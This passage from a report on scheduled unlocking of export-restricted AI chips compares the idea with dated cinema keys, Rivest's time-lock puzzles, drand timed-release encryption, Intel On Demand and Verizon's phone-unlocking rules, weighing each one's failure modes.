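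*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) is more pessimistic about putting these controls on the AI chip itself. It predicts that they will probably have flaws that nobody can repair without a major effort, which could mean replacing millions of chips. The risk is greatest for complex or changing rules, so a short, fixed schedule should be easier to secure than a full flexHEG. The paper suggests instead separating the hardware that checks the work from the hardware that does it. A flexHEG partly does this by using a second processor, but a flaw in the case or the connection between the two chips could still be impossible to fix.

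*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a design that doesn't need a processor both sides trust. Optical splitters on a data center's outside connection would give each side its own copy of the signal, so both could check the device that records digests of the traffic. The operator could later have to show what work produced a given digest. This check could help reveal undeclared work, but it can't limit a chip to 25% of its compute or unlock it on a set date.

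## Cinema projectors: dated keys that work offline

Movie theaters already use dated unlocking on a large scale. A theater can receive an encrypted film before its release, and a separate key message lets one named device play it between two set dates. According to Cinepedia, an online reference on digital cinema, there are about 150,000 screens worldwide. A government that sold 50,000 AI chips with three dated licenses each would issue about as many messages as a studio that sent one key to every screen.

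Digital Cinema Initiatives (DCI), a consortium of the major Hollywood studios, sets the security rules for digital cinema equipment. The Society of Motion Picture and Television Engineers (SMPTE) standardizes the messages that deliver the keys.

### From encrypted film to playback

The distributor encrypts a film once and can send the same copy everywhere. Version 1.3 of DCI's *Digital Cinema System Specification* calls encrypted content "purpose neutral and safe", because nobody can watch it without the key.

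A sealed module called the media block decrypts the film during the show. The module generates its own key pair, and the private key never leaves it. The manufacturer issues a certificate, a signed file that links the public key to the device's make, model and serial number.

When a theater books a film, the distributor or its contractor prepares a key delivery message for that theater's media block. Under SMPTE's *D-Cinema Operations* (2023), the message carries each film key in a 138-byte block, encrypted so that only that media block can read it.

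| Contents | Bytes | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Code for this type of message | 16 | Stops an attacker from substituting another kind of message |
| Fingerprint of the signer's certificate | 20 | Stops another distributor from signing the block as its own |
| ID of the film version | 16 | Limits the key to that version |
| Key type and key ID | 20 | Separates the keys for picture, sound and subtitles |
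| Start time | 25 | Sets when the key begins to work |
| End time | 25 | Sets when it stops |
| Film key | 16 | Decrypts the film |

The distributor signs the whole message, which includes a readable copy of the dates. The encrypted dates are the definitive ones, so a theater gains nothing by editing the readable copy.

In SMPTE's example, the key works from May 1 to June 30, 2004. Suppose the theater receives the film and the message on April 20. The media block could decrypt the film that day, but it has to refuse until May 1. Before it plays the film, it checks that:

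1. The signer and the film ID inside the encrypted block match the rest of the message.
2. The playlist, a signed list of the film's picture and sound files, is genuine and matches the keys.
3. The projector is on the list of trusted devices in the message.
4. The time on its own clock falls between the two dates.

The media block can do all this without an outside connection. A show that starts before the end time may run up to six hours past it, and the media block then deletes the expired keys.

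A distributor can send a second message with different dates for the same film, to allow a preview or extend a run. But SMPTE provides no message that cancels one already delivered, so until the end date the distributor can add to a theater's permission but not reduce it, much as under a permissive ratchet. After selling a chip with a scheduled unlock, the authorizer could likewise add a license with an earlier start date. The chip would need the date check that Petrie's firmware design lacks, and the last license would need no end date.

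### The clock inside the media block

The secure clock sits in the media block and runs on a battery when the power is off, as Cinepedia's *Media Block* explains. The manufacturer sets it to within a second of the correct time, and nobody can reset it afterwards. Under DCI's rules, the theater may adjust it by up to six minutes in either direction each calendar year, and the media block logs every adjustment. ISDCF's *Terms*, a glossary from the Inter-Society Digital Cinema Forum, gives the same limit but converts it to 300 seconds instead of 360. The clock may gain or lose up to 30 seconds a month, or six minutes a year, which the permitted adjustment is just enough to correct.

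This is more than accurate enough for a scheduled unlock. In the four-year example, the last step comes three years after the sale. Those three years fall in at most four calendar years, so the owner could move the clock forward by 24 minutes. If the clock also ran fast by 30 seconds a month, it would gain another 18 minutes, and the owner would get full capacity 42 minutes early.

A chip that unlocks more compute once a year could tolerate a clock error of an hour, but theaters need more precision because some keys last only a couple of hours. If a theater's clock drifts too far for staff to correct, the manufacturer has to supply a software patch. If it drifts more than 30 minutes, according to ISDCF, the device has to go back to the manufacturer. In the Film-Tech forum thread *Correcting drifted out of budget secure clock on DSP100*, one technician described being unable to reach anyone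 at Dolby for help during a shutdown.

A dead battery is more serious. DCI requires the battery to last at least five years and to be replaceable without losing the time. DTS's *SMS-2K-1 Digital Cinema Server Maintenance Manual* gives technicians five minutes to insert the new one. If the battery runs down completely, the media block disables itself and has to go back to the manufacturer. Any repair that opens the sealed module also requires a new key pair, and key messages made for the old pair no longer work.

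A repair like this could ruin a scheduled unlock. If the authorizer had encrypted the licenses for the chip's old key and then destroyed its own signing key, nobody could issue new licenses. The designer could avoid this by tying each license to an ID stored in the chip's fuses, which need no battery. But the owner would still depend on the manufacturer for the repair, and the restricting government might not let the chip leave the country a second time.

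The media block also monitors its enclosure day and night. If it detects a break-in, it stops and erases its keys but keeps its logs. Erasing the keys protects the film because every copy outside the media block is still encrypted. An AI chip's circuits can calculate without any key, so the sealed case that Petrie and Aarne propose may have to destroy the chip if someone tampers with it.

By contrast, a technician reports in *Doremi Dolphin DCI 1.0 secure clock lost still plays encrypted content* that an older media block was still playing encrypted films years after it lost its clock. It is unclear from the thread whether the block still enforced the keys' dates. A buyer and a government testing a locked chip would both want to know what it does without a working clock, unless it uses timed-release encryption, which doesn't need one.

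### Who vouches and who gives permission

The manufacturer declares in a certificate that a device is genuine and meets DCI's rules, but the certificate doesn't authorize the device to play any film. Each distributor does that separately, through the list of trusted devices in its key messages. The distributor can leave out a projector that has a valid certificate, or use a special entry that accepts any certified equipment the media block finds in the auditorium.

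The manufacturer can't grant permission because it doesn't have the film key. The media block doesn't need a list of approved distributors, because anyone who can put the right key in a message already has it and could decrypt the film anyway.

AI chips could copy part of this arrangement. Nvidia would certify that chip 118 is a genuine H100, much as its attestation system already does. A government, or several governments together, would sign the dated licenses, and Nvidia would have no key to sign them. A false certificate would also do less damage than in cinema, because a license for a chip that doesn't exist unlocks nothing, while a fake media block could leak a film to the whole world.

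A chip has no equivalent of the key that decrypts a film, so it has to rely on a stored public key, which the manufacturer can replace through the firmware. An engineer could imitate the encrypted film by encrypting some of the code that the chip needs in order to run faster. This would make it harder for the owner to unlock the chip early, but a manufacturer such as Nvidia could still write and sign replacement code.

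Manufacturers of media blocks also write the firmware that checks the dates, and could presumably sign a version that ignored them. But they have good reason not to, because distributors could then refuse to send keys for the next film to their devices. Theaters have some protection too, because DCI designed the system so that competing suppliers could provide the equipment. A theater can replace a media block without buying a new projector, while the owner of an H100 can't replace its security chip with another company's.

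For a scheduled unlock, these pressures would mostly protect the government. If Nvidia unlocked chips early, the US government could deny Nvidia its next export licenses. If Nvidia unlocked them late, the buyer could do little, especially if the government had asked for the delay. Separating the two roles would stop Nvidia from issuing licenses, but Nvidia could still delay an unlock through its firmware.

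### Keys and certificates that failed

The best-known failure happened in Germany in December 2009, when more than 70 screens couldn't show *Avatar* in 3D on its release because their keys were missing or wrong. The Register's *Crypto snafu grounds 3D Avatar screenings in Germany* (2009) reported that Deluxe, which supplied the keys, hadn't provided enough valid ones. The trade site Celluloid Junkie said it was more likely that one of the studio's field offices hadn't passed on some late bookings. Either way, the theaters had the film and the equipment but depended on somebody to send the keys at the last minute. A scheduled unlock would have the same weakness if the authorizer didn't send the licenses until they were due.

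Keys can also arrive on time with the wrong dates. In *Keys that expire too soon* (2022), a projectionist describes a trade screening planned for noon whose key expired at 11:59 a.m. instead of 11:59 p.m. An authorizer could make a similar mistake in a license for year four, and if it had already destroyed its signing key, it couldn't issue a correction. The buyer should therefore be able to read the dates and have each chip check its licenses before the authorizer destroys the signing key.

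Other films failed to play even though their keys were valid. The company that prepares a film signs its playlist, and the certificate behind that signature has its own expiry date. ISDCF's *CPL Signer Certificate Expiry FAQ* (2024) reports that when one of these certificates expired, some systems from GDC, Sony and Christie could not play the affected films. On some Dolby equipment, only the immersive soundtrack failed. A similar problem had occurred in June 2023, when a certificate used by Deluxe and Disney expired.

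A scheduled unlock could fail in the same way. Suppose the authorizer signs a year-four license on the day of sale, but the certificate for its signing key expires after two years. A chip that checks the certificate on the unlock date would reject a license that was valid when the buyer received it. The authorizer could prevent this by using a certificate that outlasts the schedule, or the designer could have the chip store the authorizer's public key without an expiry date.

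Manufacturers' certificates in media blocks can expire too. Those in five older Dolby and Doremi models were due to expire on November 30, 2025. Dolby warned customers that servers without an update would "permanently stop functioning", according to *Y2K-Type Tech Issue Could Impact Many Cinemas in the Coming Weeks*. The update extended the certificates to January 14, 2038, and a technician's summary of Dolby's bulletin in *Dolby to issue a patch to extend media block public certificates* describes it as free. At a meeting on October 22, ISDCF (2025) still expected the expiry to become a major news story in late November. The number of servers that missed the deadline is unknown.

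Dolby's role was to vouch for these devices, but the expiry date also let it control whether they kept working. It used that control to help its customers, which a chipmaker under pressure from its government might not do. If an AI chip needed a valid manufacturer's certificate to use its licenses, and the certificate expired in year three, the chipmaker could block the year-four unlock by declining to renew the certificate, without forging a license or changing the schedule.

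### How far the comparison goes

SMPTE's example key lasts 60 days. The last license in the four-year schedule would sit unused for three years before taking effect, about 18 times as long. Over that time, batteries are more likely to fail, certificates to expire and firmware to change. Cinema equipment lasts for many years mostly because manufacturers keep repairing and updating it, and a buyer who wants a schedule that works without anyone's help can't count on that support.

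Mistakes also do much less harm to theaters than to chip buyers. A theater with a bad key can phone for another, and if it doesn't arrive in time, the theater loses a showing. A chip buyer could lose a year of extra capacity, and may be unable to get a replacement key if the authorizer has destroyed its own key or wants the delay.

The biggest difference from chip unlocking is what each side wants. A distributor makes money when its film plays, so it wants the key to work on opening day as much as the theater does. The system was designed mainly to stop theaters from showing or copying films without permission, not to protect them from a distributor that regretted the deal. A distributor can still hold back a key until the last minute, and a government that has promised to unlock a rival's chips may want to do the same.

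## Time-lock puzzles and public beacons: releasing a key when nobody decides

A film distributor can withhold a key from a theater, but with timed-release encryption the chip owner already has the license and only has to wait until it becomes readable. In *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996) wanted a message that even its sender couldn't decrypt early. They credited Timothy May with first discussing the problem, in 1993, and explored solving it with long computations or trusted outsiders.

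### Squaring in sequence

Rivest and colleagues rejected the simplest puzzle, which is to encrypt a secret, such as a license, with a short key, discard the key and let the owner try every possibility. They did so because a thousand computers can search a thousand times as fast as one, and because a lucky solver may find the key early. A buyer with a data center full of processors would open such a puzzle well before the intended date.

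"Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto" proposes a puzzle made of a long series of squarings. Each squaring starts from the result of the one before, so extra computers don't help.

Suppose the puzzle maker picks the primes 11 and 23 and publishes their product, 253. The solver starts with 2 and squares it ten times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by 253:

4, 16, 3, 9, 81, 236, 36, 31, 202, 71

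The last number hides the key. If the last number is 71 and the key is 100, the maker publishes their sum, 171. A solver who reaches 71 subtracts it from 171 to get the key.

The maker can get to 71 faster by knowing the primes. Squaring 2 ten times is the same as raising it to the power 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The maker subtracts one from each prime and multiplies the results, 10 × 22 = 220. By Euler's theorem, the maker can then replace 1,024 with its remainder after division by 220, which is 144, because 2¹⁴⁴ also leaves 71 when divided by 253. This saves little in a ten-step puzzle, but in a puzzle of 80 trillion squarings with a 2,048-bit product, it cuts the maker's work to a few thousand steps.

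Anyone who can factor the published product can use the same shortcut, so real puzzles use primes about 300 digits long, and the maker erases them afterwards. Without the primes, nobody knows how to avoid the squarings, but *Simple Verifiable Delay Functions* (Pietrzak, 2018) describes it as a conjecture that they must be done in sequence.

### The 35-year puzzle

In April 1999, MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science celebrated its 35th anniversary with a time capsule, to be opened when somebody solved LCS35, a puzzle Rivest designed to last another 35 years. In his talk *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*, he explained how he chose the puzzle's length. He estimated that a 1999 computer could do 3,000 squarings a second, and assumed that speeds would rise by 22% a year until 2012 and 7.5% a year after that. This gave about 80 trillion squarings.

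Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught programmer from Belgium, solved the puzzle on April 15, 2019, about 15 years early. According to MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT's 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle*, he used a free arithmetic library and an Intel Core i7-6700, a processor found in ordinary PCs. MIT's announcement says he took three and a half years, while Rivest (2019), in *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle*, says three years and three months.

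A second team, Cryptophage, led by Simon Peffers, finished on May 10 after two months. It ran a new squaring algorithm by Erdinç Öztürk of Sabancı University on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure for a particular task. The speeds in the table are calculated from the reported times.

| Solver | Squarings per second | Time for 80 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 computer, never upgraded | 3,000 | 845 years |
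| Fabrot's PC | about 780,000 | 3 years 3 months |
| Cryptophage's FPGA | about 15 million | 2 months |

Rivest had forecast that computers would be about 20 times as fast as in 1999 by the time Fabrot was working on the puzzle. Fabrot's PC was about 260 times as fast, and the FPGA about 5,000 times. Neither solver found a way to skip squarings. When MIT announced the solution, Rivest said the resources needed for each squaring had fallen by much more than he predicted.

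He then set a new puzzle, which is expected to last at least 15 years, according to MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations*. ScienceBlogs' *Ron Rivest publishes new time lock puzzle* (2019) reports that it has a 3,072-bit product and requires 2⁵⁶ squarings. That is about 900 times as many squarings as LCS35 and would take 150 years at Cryptophage's speed, so the 15-year estimate allows for another large increase in speed.

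### A puzzle around a chip license

Suppose an authorizer wants to lock a year-four license for three years. If it sets the number of squarings for a PC like Fabrot's, an owner with hardware like Cryptophage's will read the license in under two months. If it sets the number for the faster hardware, an owner with a PC will wait about 58 years. Owning more AI chips doesn't help, because the chips can't divide the squarings between them. But a state-backed buyer, the kind a restricting government probably worries about most, could pay for a faster squaring machine.

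The puzzle also opens only if somebody runs a computer to solve it. Rivest and colleagues point out that a ten-year puzzle needs a computer running for ten years, and that starting five years late delays the answer by about five years. They thought the method was best suited to delays of less than a month. For a scheduled unlock, the running cost would at least be small, because one series of squarings could reveal the keys for years two, three and four in turn, and each key could decrypt the licenses for every chip the owner had bought.

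Factoring the product looks like a smaller danger for now. In a passage quoted in sectt's *Time Capsule*, Rivest warned solvers of LCS35 that factoring would break the puzzle, but he thought it unlikely without a breakthrough. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) describes two factoring records set within 16 days in September 2026. According to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026), Stephen Weis set the second by using Anthropic's Claude to adapt existing software, and factored an 896-bit number in ten days. The work took the equivalent of about 30 years of processing on a single graphics chip. A 2,048-bit number is roughly 35 billion times harder to factor, by the estimate in *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a site that tracks such records. At that rate, factoring one would take about a trillion chip-years.

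### Encrypting to a future signature

Rivest and colleagues' other method uses agents who each publish a new secret at regular times, such as every hour. The sender splits the key so that, for example, any three of five agents can release it together. They recommended agents over puzzles when exact timing mattered.

The League of Entropy, a group of companies, universities and foundations, now runs a similar public service called drand, which produces public random numbers. Every three seconds, the operators of its quicknet network jointly sign the number of the current round. *tlock* (Gailly, Melissaris and Romailler, 2023) shows how to use these signatures as decryption keys. Since the rounds follow a fixed timetable, a license meant for three years from now can be encrypted to the round 31,564,800 places ahead.

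The scheme works as follows:

1. The operators share a secret number, *s*, and publish a public key made from it.
2. The authorizer picks a random number, *r*, and combines it with the public key and the future round number. The result encrypts the license.
3. The authorizer gives the owner the encrypted license and a public value made from *r*, then erases *r*.
4. When the round arrives, the operators sign its number using *s*. The owner combines the signature with the public value, gets the same result as the authorizer did, and decrypts the license.

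The two results match because of an operation called a pairing, which in effect multiplies the secret numbers behind its inputs without revealing them. If *s* is 5 and *r* is 3, the authorizer combines a public value made from 5 with the private number 3, and the owner later combines a public value made from 3 with a signature made from 5. Both get the same value, which depends on the product, 15. In symbols, e(*s*G, H)ʳ = e(*r*G, *s*H), where e is the pairing, G is a fixed point on an elliptic curve, H is a point calculated from the round number, and *s*H is the signature.

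No operator knows *s*, because each holds only a share of it. A simple version of this scheme uses the line y = 5 + 2x, whose height at x = 0 is the secret, 5. Three operators hold its heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 7, 9 and 11. Any two of them can draw the line and find 5, but one height alone fits every possible secret. The League uses a more complicated curve, so that more operators have to take part, and they combine their partial signatures instead of their shares. The operators also created the secret jointly, so it has never existed in one place.

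Drand's operators sign only the number of each round and don't learn who has encrypted what. An authorizer can withhold a license from a single buyer, but the operators could delay that buyer's unlock only if they stopped signing for everybody, including Filecoin, a data storage network that relies on drand to produce its blocks.

### Collusion and silence

drand's *Security Model* requires the threshold, the number of operators needed for a signature, to be more than half. If that many collude, they can work out the signatures for all future rounds, and an owner with their help could read a year-four license on the day of sale. If too few are online, the network stops and nobody can decrypt anything new until enough of them return.

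The League had 15 member organizations in mid-2026, according to drand's *Join us as a partner!*, down from the more than twenty listed on an older page. Its latest known thresholds date from 2023. The last row of the table assumes one node (a computer running the software) per member and the lowest threshold the rules allow.

| Network | Nodes | Threshold | Nodes needed for early release | Nodes needed to stop it |
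|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main network, early 2023 | 23 | 13 | 13 | 11 |
| fastnet, mid-2023 | 21 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| fastnet, planned reduction | 14 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| 15 current members | 15 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

If separate custodians each hold a full set of licenses, every added custodian makes early release more likely. A threshold avoids this problem. If each of 15 operators had an independent 5% chance of colluding, the chance that at least eight would collude is about 1 in 5 million. The chance that at least eight would refuse to sign is the same if each has an independent 5% chance of refusing.

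But operators aren't independent if they answer to the same government. The older membership list, in League of Entropy's *Providing publicly verifiable Decentralized Randomness as a Service*, has 24 entries. Eight have a base in the United States, six in Switzerland and three in China. If each member ran one node and the threshold was 13, the US government would have needed 12 members to stop the network, which it could have reached with help from Britain, France, Germany and Portugal.

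Operators also run the same software. *drand v2.0 security post-mortem* (McClurg, 2025) describes a flaw, present from June 2024 to February 2025, that could have let a single rogue operator expel the others, lower the threshold to the number of nodes it controlled and recover the group's secret. A member found the flaw while writing another version of the software, and the maintainers released a fix the next day. McClurg is confident that nobody exploited it on any major network, because an attack would have been obvious at once. But detecting an attack would not have kept a government's licenses locked, because the buyer would already have held them all in encrypted form and could have opened them with the stolen secret.

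Over a four-year schedule, some operators will leave and others will join. drand handles this by "resharing", which gives the new group fresh shares of the same secret. The public key doesn't change, so licenses encrypted under the old group still open. However, enough former operators who had kept their old shares could still reconstruct the secret.

### The network that closed

McClurg (2024), in *Post-mortem following testnet outage on 21st of February*, reports that a test network stopped for about 45 minutes in February 2024, but that the League's main network had run without interruption since August 2020. League of Entropy's *DRAND network status* showed 100% uptime over 90 days in mid-2026.

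But the League has deliberately closed one network that people could use for timed release, fastnet, which it launched on March 1, 2023. Four months later, Romailler (2023), in *fastnet is being sunset, long live quicknet*, announced that fastnet would close that December because its signatures departed slightly from a technical standard. The departure posed no security problem, but running both fastnet and its replacement, quicknet, would have nearly doubled the load on the operators' machines. Romailler warned that nobody could ever decrypt messages locked to a date after the closure, because the operators would delete their key shares. The League couldn't contact the people affected, since anyone can use the network without registering. drand later gave users until October 31, 2024, to move to quicknet.

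If an authorizer had encrypted a three-year license to fastnet in the network's first month, then destroyed its own copies and signing key, the buyer's chip could never have reached the next step, because the League voted to close the network for ordinary engineering reasons.

Splitting the key among several agents, as Rivest and colleagues proposed, would guard against this. If the authorizer used three unrelated beacons and any two could release the key, one could fail without harming the buyer, and early release would require collusion within two of them. A puzzle would be a worse backup, because one long enough to hold back the fastest solver could keep an ordinary owner waiting for decades.

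Funding may be a weak point too. Protocol Labs, which developed drand, spun off the team as a separate company, Randamu. Filecoin awarded drand $120,000 in 2026 for operation and maintenance, and another Filecoin grant provided $31,000 for relays and quarterly resharing. McClurg wrote in 2025 that the project had been unable to fund rewards for people who report flaws. A government and a buyer could easily pay for their own beacon and choose its operators the way they would choose approvers in a k-of-n scheme. But stopping a beacon that only one buyer's chips depended on would inconvenience nobody else.

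### From encrypted license to unlocked chip

With a public beacon, the authorizer signs each step's licenses on the day of sale and encrypts them to the beacon round for that step's unlock date. It has nothing to sign on that date, so the unlock can happen even if the authorizer has gone out of business. The owner decrypts the licenses outside the chip, so the chip doesn't need an internet connection or have to support drand. A quicknet signature is 48 bytes long, so someone could carry it into an isolated data center on a slip of paper.

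One round's signature opens every license locked to that round. In tests by Gailly and colleagues, a consumer processor decrypted about 1,000 keys a second, so the owner of 50,000 chips could decrypt a year's licenses in under a minute.

Rivest and colleagues acknowledge that an encrypted message might be junk, and a chip buyer would find out only on the unlock date. A spot check could reduce this risk. Before the sale, the buyer picks 100 of 10,000 chips at random, and the authorizer reveals their licenses and the random numbers used to encrypt them. The buyer repeats the encryption and compares the results. If 5% of the licenses were junk, the check would catch at least one 99.4% of the time. The 100 checked chips could then unlock early, unless the government leaves them out of the sale.

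The government also has to trust the authorizer not to leak readable copies of the licenses or, with a puzzle, the two primes.

In the longer term, a large enough quantum computer could factor a puzzle's product or calculate the beacon operators' secret from their public key. Gailly and colleagues say such a computer would expose everything encrypted with their scheme, and in 2023 they left a quantum-resistant version to future work. *Is RSA broken?* cites an estimate that breaking a 2,048-bit product would take fewer than a million error-prone qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. It also lists NIST's plan to discourage such encryption from 2030 and disallow it from 2035. A four-step schedule that began in December 2026 would reach 100% in December 2029, but a ten-year schedule would run past both dates. The authorizer couldn't strengthen the encryption halfway through, because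 the owner would already have a copy encrypted the old way.

A smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, could add conditions other than a date, such as a payment. It can't store the license key, because everyone can read a public blockchain. Gailly and colleagues suggest that a contract could instead instruct a group of operators to release a signature once its conditions are met. The operators could still collude or refuse. If the condition were a passed inspection, somebody would have to report the result and could delay the unlock by staying silent. Some contracts use future-drand, a library that gives them access to drand's random numbers. According to its documentation, these contracts stop working if drand moves to a new network or halts.

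A government that changes its mind can still order or persuade the manufacturer to sign firmware that rejects the licenses. Timed release makes this more tempting, because the government can't take back the encrypted licenses and can't easily silence a beacon whose operators are spread over several countries.

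## Unlocks on products already sold: Intel processors and Verizon phones

A manufacturer can stop or delay an unlock without signing hostile firmware, either by closing the program that delivers the unlock or by getting permission to deliver it later. Intel sold server processors with features that customers could activate after purchase, and appears to have closed the program within three years. Verizon had to unlock its phones after 60 days, until its regulator lifted the requirement in January 2026.

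### Turning on a dormant part of a processor

Intel's 4th-generation Xeon server processors, launched in January 2023, contain accelerators, circuits that speed up particular jobs such as compressing or encrypting data. On some models, Intel left accelerators off until the customer paid for them, an arrangement it first called Software Defined Silicon and later Intel On Demand. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative*, customers could pay once to activate a feature permanently or pay based on use.

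Box (2022), in *Intel Software Defined Silicon*, describes the driver that Intel wrote for activating features on computers running Linux. An activation works as follows:

1. The owner's software writes an authentication key certificate into permanent memory inside the processor. The processor will use this key to check activation files.
2. The software sends the processor a capability activation payload, a file that turns on one particular feature. The processor checks the file with the key and, if it is genuine, changes its own configuration.
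3. The owner turns the server off and on again, and the feature becomes available.

The driver handles each processor separately, so a server with two processors needs two activations. Intel presumably made each payload valid for only one processor, as Petrie does with his licenses.

The processor checks the payload itself, so this process shouldn't need a connection to Intel's servers. But the customer first has to get the payload, and only Intel or someone it has authorized can issue one.

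A payload is much like a chip license, except that a Xeon keeps its new configuration after a restart, while Petrie's chips lose their remaining allowance. Like Petrie's firmware licenses, Intel's process doesn't involve checking a date.

### How On Demand ended

Intel archived On Demand's public code repository in November 2025 and removed most of the program's documentation from its website, according to Tom's Hardware, which cited the Linux news site Phoronix. Tom's Hardware concluded, without citing any announcement from Intel, that the company had abandoned the program and would leave it out of its next generation of Xeons.

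The repository closed 34 months after the processors launched. A chip bought at launch on the four-year schedule from 25% to 100% would have been due for its last step two months later.

A permanently activated feature should keep working, because the processor stores the change. An owner with an uninstalled payload can probably still install it, since archiving a repository only stops further changes to the code, and the driver has been part of Linux since 2022. An owner who hasn't bought a payload needs Intel to issue one, and it is unclear whether Intel still does.

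If an AI chip's owner had to order each license when it was due, the loss would depend on when the program closed. If it closed during year one, the chip would stay at 25% and provide 1.0 of the promised 2.5 chip-years, or 40%. If it closed during year two, the owner would get 1.75 chip-years, or 70%, and if it closed during year three, 2.25, or 90%. In each case, the chip would also stay below full capacity for the rest of its life.

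On Demand may have closed because few people wanted it. Tom's Hardware reports that server customers disliked paying extra for circuits already inside the processors they had bought, and doubts that the program ever became popular. Intel had met similar criticism in 2010, when it launched the Intel Upgrade Service, which sold codes for unlocking features on cheap home computers. It ended that program the following year.

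IBM has sold dormant capacity in its mainframes for decades, which shows that such a program can last. A mainframe can arrive with more processors than the customer has paid for, and a configuration record in IBM's internal code sets how many may run. A customer who needs more capacity orders a new record, which the machine can usually apply without stopping. IBM also sells backup capacity. The customer stores a record on the machine in advance and activates it if another data center fails. The program has probably lasted because IBM builds the whole machine, services it for many years and earns money when customers turn on more capacity. Its customers include banks that would pay a great deal to avoid an interruption.

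A chipmaker that received the full price upfront would have less reason than IBM to keep an unlocking program going. In year four, it would be paying staff to issue licenses for an old product that no longer brought in revenue. The buyer could change this by holding back part of the price. On a $100 million order, for example, it might pay $70 million on delivery and $10 million at each of the three later steps. The chipmaker would then lose the remaining payments if it closed the program, and would have a reason to argue against a government that wanted a delay. But it would have to trust the buyer to pay, so a bank or another third party might need to hold the money.

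### Where Verizon's unlocking duty came from

American phone companies often sell phones that work only on their own networks. Verizon had to follow stricter rules than its main rivals because of the radio spectrum it uses. In 2007, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications, was preparing to auction licenses for a group of frequencies called the Upper 700 MHz C Block. It decided that companies holding these licenses could not lock phones. The commission wanted to give consumers more choice, according to the agency that advises the president on telecommunications (NTIA, 2019). Verizon won most of the licenses.

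In 2019, Verizon asked for permission to lock each phone for 60 days. It said thieves were using stolen identities to get phones on credit and then selling them. It also said it had lost almost 210,000 phones to fraud in 2018, at a cost of about $190 million. NTIA supported a short lock but wanted Verizon to unlock each phone as soon as the first payment cleared, and to let honest customers request an earlier unlock.

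The FCC granted the full 60 days in *Service Rules for the 698-746, 747-762 and 777-792 MHz Bands* (2019). It thought NTIA's exceptions would add complexity without helping consumers enough to justify it. After 60 days, Verizon had to unlock the phone automatically, even if the customer hadn't asked and still owed money on it. The only exception was for phones that Verizon had found, within the 60 days, were bought fraudulently.

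Verizon's duty to unlock phones grew in 2021, when it bought TracFone, a prepaid phone company with about 20 million customers. TracFone had been keeping each phone locked for a year. Verizon agreed to apply the 60-day limit to TracFone phones on its network, and the FCC made this part of its approval of the purchase.

The lock is software that stops a phone from working on another company's network. The phone company either removes it or asks the manufacturer to. According to a user's answer in the Apple forum thread *Carrier Lock on SIM card*, Apple's activation server records whether an iPhone is locked. If that is right, the phone doesn't count the 60 days itself. The unlock is "automatic" only in that the customer doesn't have to ask for it, and Verizon still has to act on time.

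### Verizon's case for a longer lock

Verizon asked the FCC in May 2025 to lift the requirement. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Verizon Wants FCC to Lift Mobile Phone Unlocking Mandate*, Verizon argued in its petition that the rule "distorts the marketplace" and harms consumers while helping international criminals. Verizon said it had lost 784,703 phones to fraud in 2023. In one scheme around New York, buyers activated 18,000 discounted iPhones on $30 plans, paid for one month and never used the phones, which resellers later advertised for sale.

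Public Knowledge (2025), a consumer advocacy group, opposed the request together with 11 other organizations and individuals. It pointed out that AT&T and T-Mobile lock phones for much longer and also report high rates of fraud. It said Verizon had not shown how much more a thief could earn from a phone that unlocked after 60 days. It also argued that Verizon had voluntarily bought spectrum with this condition attached and accepted the TracFone condition, and that releasing Verizon would teach other companies that they could escape such conditions "simply by waiting a few years" and asking for an exception.

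Verizon's total losses don't prove its case. It reported nearly four times as many stolen phones in 2023, when it had a 60-day lock, as in 2018, when it had none. But it had gained many customers by buying TracFone, and the two figures may not count the same kinds of fraud. Its better evidence comes from TracFone, where it reported that fraud rose about 55% after the lock was cut from a year to 60 days. The Rural Wireless Association, which represents smaller phone companies, suggested that customers might have canceled their service early for reasons other than fraud, such as moving house.

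The FCC sided with Verizon on January 12, 2026, in *Service Rules for the 698-746, 747-762 and 777-792 MHz Bands* (2026). It accepted that 60 days was too short to detect fraud and said Verizon should be able to compete on the same terms as its rivals. Verizon promised to follow the wireless industry's voluntary code instead. Under the code, a company unlocks a phone once the customer has paid it off, or within a year of activation if the phone is prepaid, subject to reasonable conditions on payment and use.

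The head of the FCC's wireless bureau issued the decision, so the commissioners didn't have to vote. The decision is a waiver, so the 2007 rule remains in the regulations but no longer binds Verizon. The AI Diffusion Rule similarly stayed in the regulations after officials stopped enforcing it. The waiver has no set end date and lasts until the FCC adopts an industry-wide policy. The bureau refused a request to limit it to 180 days.

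Some objectors said Verizon had paid less for the spectrum because of the unlocking condition. The bureau replied that Verizon had been subject to the rule for 18 years, longer than the original term of its licenses, and so would not receive a windfall. This reasoning is worrying for anyone relying on a long schedule, because a government that had raised a chip's limit to 75% could also argue that it had already kept most of its promise.

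### What has happened since

Verizon lengthened its lock periods within days, first for its prepaid brands and then for phones on monthly plans. The table shows how the terms changed.

| Date | Verizon monthly plans | TracFone brands |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2019 | No lock | One year (under separate ownership) |
| After the 2021 purchase | 60 days | 60 days |
| April 2025 | 60 days | 60 days of paid service |
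| Late January 2026 | Until the customer has paid for the phone | 365 days of paid service |

For a customer on a two-year payment plan, which NTIA described as common in 2019, the new terms could extend the lock from 60 days to two years. The customer can shorten it by paying early. iDrop News' *Planning to Get an iPhone on Verizon Prepaid?* reports that customers of the prepaid brands can't shorten the lock this way, and that their 365-day count pauses whenever they stop paying for service. A customer who stopped for three months would wait about 15 months for the unlock.

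PhoneArena adds that these customers now have to request the unlock, which used to be automatic. Under Verizon's *Device Unlocking Policies*, updated in February 2026, phones on Verizon's own prepaid plans still unlock automatically after 365 days of paid service. Verizon also promises never to relock a phone it has unlocked.

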